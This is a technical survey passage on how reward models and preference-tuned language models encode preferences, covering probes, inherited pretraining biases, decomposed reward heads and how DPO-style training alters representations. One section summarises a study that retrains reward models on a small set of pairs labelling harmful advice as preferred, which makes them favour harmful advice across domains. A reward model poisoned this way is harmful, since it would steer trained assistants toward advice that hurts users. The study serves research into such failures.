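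The correlation of 0.63 is compatible with two main interpretations. While learning to predict text, the model may have learned to represent what the current speaker wants, because this helps predict what the speaker will write next. Instruction tuning would then reuse that representation for the assistant. Alternatively, the pre-trained model may represent only descriptive features, such as difficulty or harmfulness, that correlate with the later preferences. The choice of token could also explain part of the gap, since the probe read the last token of the prompt in the pre-trained model and the start of the model's turn in the instruction-tuned model. Repeating the persona experiment on the pre-trained model would help distinguish these interpretations, because a purely descriptive probe should fail when the speaker's tastes change.

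### Confidence is not preference

A model might also have a direction for how well it is doing, which could easily be mistaken for a preference direction. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for one in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To compute the direction, they used the next paragraph the assistant wrote after discovering the rule, and subtracted the average hidden state before the paragraph satisfies the rule from the average afterwards.

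The resulting axis distinguished "before" from "after" tokens with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 new rules. This result alone is weak evidence, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. Other tests are more convincing. Values on the axis were higher when the model said that its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and fell just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering towards high values made the model backtrack less and write code with fewer comments. Steering towards low values had the opposite effects.

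Jiang and colleagues then examined how preference training affects this axis by using DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from lists of four or five. The preferred word had the highest value on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the value of the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. On an unrelated coding task, the trained models wrote fewer comments when asked to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, as if they had become more confident.

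DPO therefore changed an existing direction that does not appear in its loss. But in nearly two thirds of trials, the preferred word still did not have the highest value on the axis, so the axis can't be the only place where the models store the new preference. Raising an option's value on the axis within the user's prompt also did not make the model choose it more often. Gilg and colleagues found the opposite with their direction in Gemma, where steering the tokens of a task almost completely determined the choice. The team concludes that the axis represents the model's confidence in its current course rather than how desirable a word is.

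Distinguishing preference from confidence matters for a baseline because fluent, assured responses may score highly on a confidence axis whether or not people prefer them. If the main preference direction lies close to such an axis, the probe may depend on signs of confidence. Testing the probe on pairs of responses that sound equally confident would help check this.

### What reward models inherit

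The evidence so far concerns directions that a reward model could use. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that a finished reward model's preferences are also influenced by the model it was built from. They studied ten public reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The team compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with the ranks of words about relationships, such as "love".

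Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply scoring familiar words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one gave its top scores to "Freedom".

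The same difference appears in the probabilities that the original language models give to these words, including the pre-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. To compare two language models, the team used the log of the ratio of their probabilities for each word, which acts as an implicit reward, as in DPO. They weighted it by the average of the two probabilities so that words neither model would write would not dominate the results. In all 21 combinations of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" when Llama's probability was divided by Gemma's.

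Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600 or so steps. In runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. The team also tested a pair of reward models from other developers, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and still differed strikingly. The method used to train that pair is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases as well.

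The strongest reason to measure a model before reward training is that differences between reward models can predate that training. A researcher who examined only the finished models would probably attribute their different values to the preference data, although the difference was there before either model had seen any. A researcher could make the same mistake about concentration. If a reward model based on Llama has a lower participation ratio than one based on Gemma, training may have lowered the ratio, or Llama's may have been lower to begin with.

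The size of the effect is uncertain for other models. The ten reward models come from only two families, and the controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which limits the changes to each weight matrix. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference. One-word answers also differ greatly from the long responses that reward models usually score.

The study measures how reward models rank words, so it doesn't show how many directions their preferences occupy. Suppose two language models have hidden states with two entries, and every training comparison gives the difference vector (1, 0) in both. Both reward models then learn a head that points along (1, 0), with the same accuracy and a participation ratio of 1. But if the vector from "Love" to "Freedom" is (0.3, 1) in one model and (−0.3, 1) in the other, the first reward model will score "Freedom" higher and the second will score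 "Love" higher. The training data didn't determine this ranking, which depends on how each language model already represented the two words. To detect such an inherited bias, a researcher would have to compute the dot product of the preference direction with specific contrasts, such as "Love" to "Freedom", before and after training.

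## How many separate preferences the features keep apart

A scalar head outputs one score, but the hidden state it reads may still represent helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity along separate directions. Nadaf reports cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.92 between four such directions in Skywork, which suggests considerable overlap. However, these similarities don't show whether a reward model could use the directions separately.

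### Turning one dataset into many heads

Luo and colleagues designed Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) to get many reward heads out of ordinary comparisons, without asking annotators which attribute they were judging. The method has five steps:

1. Run a fixed model on both responses in each of 550,000 comparisons and save the final hidden states.
2. Subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's.
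3. Apply principal component analysis to the difference vectors. This gives as many directions as the hidden state has entries, which is 2,048 for Gemma 2B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Use each direction wᵢ as a reward head. The analysis leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so both wᵢ and −wᵢ are candidates.
5. For a new user, collect a few comparisons, compute each head's average loss Lᵢ on them, and score responses with the head Σkᵢwᵢ, where kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−Lⱼ).

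The quantity e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a head gives to the user's choices. Two heads with losses of 0.20 and 1.70, the values from the Canberra example, would get weights of 0.82 and 0.18. A head that gives each of the user's choices a probability near 100% gets only about twice the weight of a head that gives each one 50%.

The team used RPR, a test set in which each comparison has a stated criterion, such as humour, to see whether different heads capture different attributes. The table gives accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, with heads numbered from 0 in order of variance.

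| Criterion | Trained single head | Best of the first 100 heads | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Narrative | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

The best head differs between criteria, although head 9 is best for two of them and head 12 for another two. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the team chose each best head using the same comparisons it reports accuracy on, and some criteria have only slightly more than 80 comparisons. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 comparisons, the best would get about 64% right. Selection alone could therefore explain the gain for creativity, but not the gains for humour and user-friendliness.

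Luo and colleagues then combined 100 heads for each criterion. They set the weights using five comparisons for RPR and 15 for RewardBench. They ran the same procedure with 100 random heads.

| Fixed model | Test set | Trained single head | Random heads | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
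| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR | 84.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

The single head is a weak baseline because it gets no examples of the criterion. Random heads do get examples, and with the small Gemma reward model they achieve 13.4 of the 18.6 points that DRM gains over the single head on RPR. Those random heads had uniformly distributed weights, while heads with normally distributed weights reached only 77.1%. For the instruction-tuned model, the paper's text lists relative gains of 7.8% and 26% over the single head, but these figures match DRM's gains over the random heads. The gains over the single head are 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR.

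Most of the high-performing heads were among the first 40, and accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads. Each user's weighted sum is a single direction, and more heads only approximate that direction more closely, so neither number is a count of preferences.

The weights are more informative. Those for narrative correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, so the three creative criteria use nearly the same mixture of heads. Scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with narrative. A negative correlation isn't evidence of an additional dimension, because two opposed criteria can lie along the same line, as in the earlier example of groups with opposed tastes.

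The paper also does not make clear whether the team applied the centring that its derivation assumes. Centring would remove the average preference direction. In the two reward models, the first head matched a trained head anyway. Centring would matter more in the instruction-tuned model, which is not a reward model, but the paper does not report the accuracy of that model's first head.

### Six attributes, one probe each

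*Probing Preference Representations* asks the simpler question of whether a linear probe can read each attribute from a reward model at all. Its benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks. The harmlessness task uses labelled responses from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, while helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity use ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. An easy version merges the ratings into two classes and a hard version into three. For each task, the team keeps the reward model fixed and fits a linear classifier to the last token's final hidden state.

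According to the paper, no reward model ranks high on all six dimensions. The table shows results for four of the 35 models on the easy version. Its last row gives the larger class's share of the training data.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
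| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 70.1% | 90.8% | 81.9% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| Larger class in training data | 53% | 58% | 60% | 68% | 87% | 75% |

The full results don't support the conclusion well. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B placed joint sixth or better on every attribute.

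A more serious problem is that several tasks barely distinguish between models. Eleven of the 35 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if their probes gave the same answer for every response and 90.9% of the test responses belonged to that class. The paper does not give the class shares in its test sets, but the training data are similarly lopsided. RM-Gemma-2B's scores on every task look like the result of constant answers. If they are, Skywork does worse on helpfulness and correctness than a probe that ignores the hidden state, and only the harmlessness task clearly shows that the models represent the attribute.

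The probes may also be undertrained. Each gets one pass through about 10,000 to 15,000 examples in batches of 128, or roughly 80 to 115 updates, with a learning rate of at most 5×10⁻⁵. A low score could therefore result from too little training rather than from missing information in the reward model.

MRMBench appears to predict how useful a reward model will be. The team trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of data between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, then used each to train the same chatbot with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on each dimension of MRMBench's hard version correlated above 0.8 with the resulting chatbot's win rate on that dimension. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for the benchmark RM-Bench, and 0.34 for RewardBench.

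With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.59 to 0.97, and the interval for 0.34 extends up to 0.80. More training data probably improves most measures at once, which would produce high correlations on all six dimensions even if the reward models had learned only one general kind of quality. A better test of separation would be whether a reward model's accuracy on correctness predicts the chatbot's correctness better than its accuracy on verbosity does. Comparing the probes' weight vectors would also help, because six accurate probes could all use nearly the same direction.

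### Nineteen labelled heads

ArmoRM scores responses on 19 objectives, with a separate head for each, so the scores for different objectives can be compared. One person audited the heads and posted the results on an online forum, without peer review. On 1,600 responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had scores with a rank correlation above 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, and safety and honesty at 0.86. The author estimates that the 19 heads form about five independent groups.

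The weight vectors, however, were nearly at right angles to one another, and the angles accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. Scores can correlate even when their vectors are nearly perpendicular, because a small shared component along a high-variance direction can dominate both sets of scores. This may also have happened with the PRISM and Community Alignment directions. The paper suggests that the language model learned in pretraining to represent safety and helpfulness together, but the shared component could just as well be length, or anything else that varies a lot between responses.

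The audit also reports that probes can recover every head's score from the hidden states, with accuracies from 74% to 92%. This is almost guaranteed because each score is a linear function of the same hidden state, so a probe on the full state could recover it perfectly. The probes fell short of perfect accuracy because they used hidden states reduced to 50 dimensions.

The heads' accuracy in predicting human choices varied greatly between datasets. By the paper's criteria, which included at least 65% accuracy, one head was valid on HH-RLHF, 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2. Responses in HelpSteer2 have human ratings on five attributes, which made it possible to build pairs that differ mainly in one attribute. On pairs that differed in verbosity, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time, compared with 39% on HH-RLHF. The lower figure isn't evidence against the head, because a verbosity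 head need not predict choices that people made on other grounds. On 200 pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time and the safety head 71%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The audit has other weaknesses. Its 800 pairs are the first in a file that combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so if the file lists one kind first, all 800 may be of that kind. Some heads may also be mislabeled, because the audit reports results for engagement and depth, but the list of heads that ArmoRM's developers published includes neither. The correlations between scores and the angles between weight vectors don't depend on the labels, so they are the most reliable part of the audit.

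### What the comparisons contain

Hidden states can overlap because the comparisons never separate the attributes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examine this in the datasets themselves, using a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in the responses, such as whether a response has several paragraphs under headings. They distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure, because its responses differ in the relevant features, from the preferences that annotators express in their choices.

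*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that, across seven datasets, a small number of features account for most of the predictive signal that black-box models find. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts account for "much of the preference signal" in six datasets. The earlier version computed its features from text embeddings, so its result describes the comparisons rather than any reward model's hidden states. This result suggests that a reward model could fit popular datasets fairly well while representing only a handful of attributes.

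Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. For language model responses, their 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variance in difference vectors, which is 14% of what the 15 directions of greatest variance captured. But a feature can predict choices well while accounting for little variance. They also computed the variance from pairs of options drawn independently from the whole collection. Two responses drawn this way usually answer different prompts, so much of the variance probably reflects differences in topic.

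The same paper explains why more comparisons of the same kind may not help. In its example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student liked the small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. Nothing in a Bradley–Terry model favours one explanation over the other. Similarly, if correct answers in a dataset are also usually clear and complete, no analysis of its difference vectors can show which of the three properties people were rewarding.

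Preferences may also depend on the topic. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups responses by topic and uses the labels to measure whether annotators favour or disfavour a given feature in each group. This can show whether they reward the feature only where it makes sense or everywhere, in which case it may be a shortcut. The method keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. A feature with no effect would pass that check half the time by chance, so the largest effects, which the method ranks first, are the most trustworthy.

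*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains a reward model that learns its own way of grouping examples. The model has 20 small reward functions, called experts, and a router that sends each example to a few of them. After training on about 700,000 comparisons, the router divided the examples among the experts by topic and domain. One expert, for example, mostly received requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. This division is not evidence of 20 separate preferences, because two experts could reward the same qualities in different subjects, and the team set a training parameter to stop the router from relying on only a few experts. Comparing how the experts rank the same pairs of responses would show whether their preferences differ.

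### Preferences that no single reward can fit

When annotators disagree, keeping more distinctions may not help a scalar reward model. Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scalar reward can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A.

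Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how features affect this problem. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a reward gap of ln 2 (about 0.69). The three gaps would therefore have to add up to 3 ln 2 (about 2.08), but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero.

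Suppose the responses have two features, so that A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so it rates them equally, although C beats A two thirds of the time. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but no rewards it assigns will fit the cycle.

Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest value possible for a model that knows every probability, splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that remain visible through the features but that the reward does not fit. For the best possible reward in the example, the average values for comparisons between different responses are:

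| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature turns one kind of loss into the other without changing the total. In both cases, the model does best by giving all three responses the same reward.

The paper argues that a reward model's features can be too rich. Its experiments used artificial preferences, ratings of jokes and sushi, and human judgements of chatbot replies, with features from general-purpose text encoders. In each case, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

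Adding features cannot raise the lowest loss that a reward model could reach, because the model can ignore them. If the total loss rises, the cause must lie in how the researchers fitted or evaluated the reward, for example in limited data or incomplete optimisation. A higher agreement cost therefore reflects previously hidden disagreement rather than a worse reward model.

A measure of concentration that pools annotators misses a cycle in their preferences. If each response has its own axis, the three annotators' average difference vectors are proportional to (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). These sum to zero, so a pooled analysis finds no preference direction. Treating each annotator as a separate context gives three vectors that lie in a plane at 120° to one another, with a participation ratio of 2. A separate head for each annotator could fit all three perfectly.

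### Why the count may be low

A low count of directions can come from the data, pooling the annotators, or the model, and each explanation needs a different test.

The data may be too simple. This is plausible for popular datasets, since Movva and colleagues found that a few features account for most of the signal there. To test this explanation, a researcher can run the same fixed model on pairs that differ mainly in one rated attribute, such as pairs from HelpSteer2, and average the difference vectors for each of the five attributes. The participation ratio of these averages would show how far the model separates the attributes.

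Testing for pooling requires several annotators to judge similar comparisons. Otherwise, differences between their average vectors could reflect subject matter rather than taste. If separate heads predict held-out choices better than a single head, pooling hid real disagreement. Eldagla and colleagues found no such improvement for real users in PRISM and Community Alignment, but their method may have missed weaker differences in taste.

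To show that a reward model has discarded information, a researcher needs evidence that the language model it started from had that information. The natural test is to run the same probe on both models, using the same responses. In MRMBench, RM-Gemma-2B reached 54.5% on harmlessness, while a Gemma baseline of about the same size reached 68.7%, which could mean that the reward model lost information. But the two may not share a starting model, and RM-Gemma-2B's probe seems to have failed to learn, since its answers appear constant. The paper also describes its baselines inconsistently, once as trained on preference data and once as not.

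Whether adding more heads helps also depends on which explanation applies. If pooling annotators' choices has hidden their disagreement, extra heads can help, provided the researcher knows which annotator made each choice. If the data never separate two attributes, the heads can't learn to tell them apart. If the hidden states have lost the distinction, no head that reads them can recover it.

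## What training on preferences does to the representations

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare a reward model, or a language model tuned on preferences, with the model it started from. They measure different things, and some changes that look like concentration are not.

### Reversing a reward model with 1,000 pairs

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in reward models. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on harmful material in one narrow domain to become harmful in others. They started with two public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B, both already trained on 26 million comparisons.

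Each new training run used 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice. Each pair contained a sound response and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labelled as preferred. For a control, the team used 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. They tested all the models on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight domains. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so a reward model could not do well on them by recognising the style of the training pairs.

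The table shows the share of test pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. It also shows the angle between the two responses' hidden states, both at the scored token and with the hidden states averaged over all the tokens of each response.

| | Original | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: harmful response preferred | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama: angle at the scored token | 27.64° | 3.96° | 3.55° | 3.97° |
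| Llama: angle between averages | 28.85° | 23.91° | 22.25° | 22.47° |
| Qwen: harmful response preferred | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen: angle at the scored token | 31.29° | 8.00° | 11.79° | 11.73° |
| Qwen: angle between averages | 17.86° | 13.23° | 11.19° | 13.06° |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. One table gives the Llama model's preference for harm after financial training as 97.6%, which matches the average of the results for the eight domains, but two other tables give it as 95.5%. The introduction also gives the Llama control's starting angle as 29.6°, although the control starts from the same model as the other runs, at 27.64°.

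Training on one domain reversed preferences in the other seven. After medical training, the Llama model preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs from other domains, with rates from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. This suggests that the model represents the difference between sound and harmful advice similarly across domains. However, all the pairs contain the same kind of harmful advice, the kind that sounds reasonable. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two retrained Llama models preferred the harmful response in only 17% and 37% of pairs. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to about 79%.

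### Where the reversal happens

The scalar head turned by less than half a degree in each of these runs, so the reversal must come from changes in the hidden states. The reward is the cosine between the hidden state at the scored token and the head, multiplied by their lengths, which are about 145 and 0.99. In the original Llama model, the average sound response has a cosine of 0.209 and a reward of about 30, while the average harmful response has a cosine of −0.049 and a reward of about −7. The control training changed these rewards to 0.1 and −2.9, and the medical training changed them to 0.0 and 2.6. Both brought the two rewards close together, but only the medical training, which used harmful preferences, reversed their order.

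Puri and Prakash conclude that the compression is a by-product of narrow training on preferences, whatever the content. A more specific cause may be a penalty in their training recipe, with a coefficient of 0.01, that keeps rewards close to zero. This penalty is usually the coefficient times the square of the sum of a pair's two rewards. Two sound responses with rewards of 30 each would then incur a penalty of 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two equal rewards is only 0.69. The penalty may therefore have provided most of the early training signal in the control, where both responses in every training pair were sound. After this training, sound responses had an average reward of 0.1, which is what such a penalty should produce. Repeating the control without the penalty would show how much of the compression remains.

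The paper's title refers to the order of events. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the Llama models preferred the harmful response in only 8% and 3% of pairs, but the average reward gap had already shrunk from 37 to between 8 and 9. The reward gap had to shrink before the preference reversed, since a gap that moves gradually from 37 to below zero passes through small values. The early fall in the angle between the hidden states is more informative, because two responses can differ in many directions that the head ignores, so the angle did not have to shrink. The team notes that it has not shown compression to be necessary for the reversal, and suggests testing this with a training run that preserves the original reward gaps.

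They also trained the two underlying language models on the same harmful pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the harmful responses, and DPO used both responses in each pair. Here a model counts as preferring the harmful response if it gives that response a higher average log-probability per token.

| | Llama: angle | Llama: harmful preferred | Qwen: angle | Qwen: harmful preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
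| Before training | 19.0° | 24.8% | 18.9° | 22.5% |
| After SFT | 8–9° | 54–56% | 17–18° | 46–47% |
| After DPO | 51–56° | 67–71% | 26–27° | 30–31% |

DPO widened the angle in both models, although its loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as a reward model's. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always bring the hidden states of the two responses closer together. The paper's claim that DPO reversed the language models' preferences is true only of Llama, since Qwen still favoured the sound response in about 70% of pairs. The test may understate what DPO taught Qwen. DPO trains the change in a response's probability relative to the starting model, so a model can satisfy the loss on a pair while still giving the sound response a higher probability.

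The evidence for compression comes from two reward models by one developer, and most conditions were run only once. Training all the weights of the Llama model instead of a small adapter gave similar angles. The control is also imperfect, because its preferred responses were 29% longer than the others and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark.

### A smaller angle is not a lower rank

Compression in this sense differs from concentration as defined earlier. Suppose training divides every difference vector by eight. The angle between chosen and rejected responses falls from about 28° to 3.5°, and every eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix falls by a factor of 64. The participation ratio depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, so it stays the same, as do the cosines between contexts and the accuracy of a linear probe. If training instead rotated every difference vector onto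 a single line without shortening any, the angle would stay at about 28° and the participation ratio would fall to 1.

The closest Puri and Prakash come to measuring rank or any other property of the spectrum is a ratio they call collinearity, the length of the average hidden state divided by the average length of the hidden states. For harmful responses in the Llama model, it rose from 0.986 to 0.9995 after medical training, so the hidden states of different responses ended up pointing in almost exactly the same direction. But subtracting one hidden state in a pair from the other removes whatever the two share, so the difference vectors can still point in many directions when collinearity is high.

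Their published figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the difference lies along the head. Two hidden states of length 146 at an angle of 27.6° are about 70 apart. The difference along the head has a root mean square of about 40, computed from the mean and standard deviation of the reward gaps, so the head's direction accounts for (40/70)², or about 32%, of the mean squared difference. After medical training, the two states are about 9 apart and differ by 3.5 along the head, so the share is 15%. It is 14% for the control and 17% for the financial run. In the Qwen model, the share falls from 9% to between 1% and 5%.

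Training therefore greatly shortened the difference vectors, and it shortened their component along the head by an even larger factor. By this measure, the differences between sound and harmful responses became less concentrated along the direction that determines the reward. The remainder, 83–86% of the squared difference in the Llama runs, could lie in a few directions or be spread over many. Computing the spectrum on the same 799 pairs before and after training would show how it is distributed.

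### A theory with one hidden direction

Theory might predict what a reward model's features should look like after training. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified case called a single-index model. A response is a vector x with d independent entries, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its true reward depends only on its position along one hidden direction θ of length 1:

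r(x) = f(u), where u = θ·x.

The polynomial f is bounded above. The reward model is trained on r plus bounded noise. It is a network with one layer of neurons, and each neuron responds to x along its own direction. The network can predict the reward well only if training turns some of these directions towards θ.

This is hard at first because a random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to θ. With d = 4,096, a typical cosine is 1/√d, or about 0.016. How quickly a neuron moves towards θ from there depends on the shape of f. In the theory, f is a sum of Hermite polynomials (u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u, u⁴ − 6u² + 3 and so on), which are uncorrelated when u is normally distributed. A component of degree p pulls a neuron towards θ with a force proportional to the cosine between them raised to the power p − 1. At a cosine of 0.016, the pull is about 0.016 from a degree-2 component and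 about 0.000004 from a degree-4 component. The lowest degree present in f, called the information exponent, therefore determines how quickly learning starts.

Take f(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), a reward that is highest at u = ±1.7. Its only component has degree 4, so plain training would be very slow. Higuchi and colleagues instead weight each training example by e^(y/β), where y is its noisy reward and β is a temperature, so that high-reward examples count more. The training signal is then proportional to

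y·e^(y/β) = y + y²/β + …

The second term contains the square of the reward, and the square of this f has a component of degree 2. The generative exponent is the lowest degree that any transformation of the reward can produce, which here is 2. If the exponent p that governs learning is at least 2, the number of samples needed to begin learning grows roughly as d^(p−1). Weighting therefore reduces the growth from d³ to d. For d = 4,096, this is a reduction from about 69 billion samples to 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

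According to the main theorem on features, with high probability a constant fraction of neurons come to point almost exactly along θ, provided β is above a threshold that does not grow with d. A few misleading high-reward examples dominate training if β is too low, while a very high β makes all the weights nearly equal and the useful second term almost disappears.

This theory can't show that preferences are concentrated, because it assumes that the reward depends on a single direction. It also assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction, that the training data are numerical rewards, and that the network starts from random weights. In practice, developers train reward models on comparisons, starting from a pretrained language model whose hidden states vary more in some directions than in others.

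The example is still useful for interpreting probes. Because f gives u and −u the same reward, chosen and rejected responses have the same average position along θ, and the mean difference vector is zero. A linear probe on x would find no preference direction, even though the reward depends on a single direction. Once training has aligned some neurons with θ, their outputs are nonlinear functions of u, and a linear head can combine them into the reward. The baseline procedure includes a nonlinear probe because training can make a nonlinear pattern linear in this way.

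### Four components in a small model

The remaining studies examine language models tuned on preferences rather than reward models. Chaudhury claims concentration most directly, calling alignment a "directional, low rank process". In the patching experiment described earlier, copying all of the tuned Llama-3.2-1B's layer 9 activations into the base model had an average effect of 160.3 on the log-probability of preferred over rejected responses. Copying a reconstruction of those activations from their four largest components had an effect of 161.6.

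The paper is inconsistent about how much of the activations the four components contain. The figure is about 15% of the variance in the text, but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the four components reproduce nearly everything in the layer, so it is not surprising that they also reproduce the effect. The table's figure is plausible because the components were computed from the activations of all tokens without centring, and a few very large activations can dominate such an analysis, as Wang found in Qwen3-0.6B. Reconstructing the base model's own activations from four components would show how much of its normal behaviour they preserve.

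The number of comparisons is another limitation. Each pair gives one difference vector, so his 80 pairs can span at most 80 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. By the earlier formula for flat noise, even preferences spread evenly over the whole space would appear to occupy about 77. This limit applies to any claim about how many directions separate the chosen from the rejected responses in these data. It does not apply to the four components, which came from the individual tokens.

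Chaudhury also tried to identify the important layers with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. He used it to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each of 16 layers. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which he takes as evidence that the alignment signal is concentrated there. But the coefficient is −0.18, so patching had a smaller effect on pairs where the models differed more at layer 8. LASSO also tends to pick one of several correlated predictors somewhat arbitrarily, and distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated.

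Even a sound result would not isolate the effect of training on preferences. The paper describes the tuned model as having gone through supervised fine-tuning, but one figure labels the same model as DPO. The two versions also differ by everything else the developer did after pretraining, such as teaching the model the format of a conversation.

### Six ways of tuning on preferences

Starting every run from the same model avoids this problem. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B with six methods on versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. All three models had already been instruction-tuned. For each layer, the team fitted a linear probe to the difference vectors at the last token, with mirrored copies, as in the earlier baseline procedure.

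| Method | What it trains on | Effect on how well a probe can read preferences |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single responses labelled desirable or undesirable | Improves |
| GRPO | Several responses to a prompt, scored relative to their average | Improves, but less than KTO |
| PPO | Scored responses, as in standard RLHF | Little change |
| SimPO | Pairs, without a reference model | Little change |
| DPO | Pairs, relative to a reference model | Worsens in Llama and Qwen |
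| ORPO | Pairs, combined with supervised fine-tuning | Worsens in Llama and Qwen |

These results measure how well preferences can be read from the representations, not how many directions they occupy. They show that the effect of training differs between methods, and can differ between models trained with the same method.

The quality of the models' answers did not track the probe results. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers out of ten, DPO changed Llama's average from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39, although preferences had become harder to read from both models' representations. SimPO gave Llama its best score, 6.62, with little change in the probe results. Each score is an average over only 80 answers, so most of these differences may be noise. But ORPO lowered Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41, and its poor probe results may come from having badly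 damaged the models.

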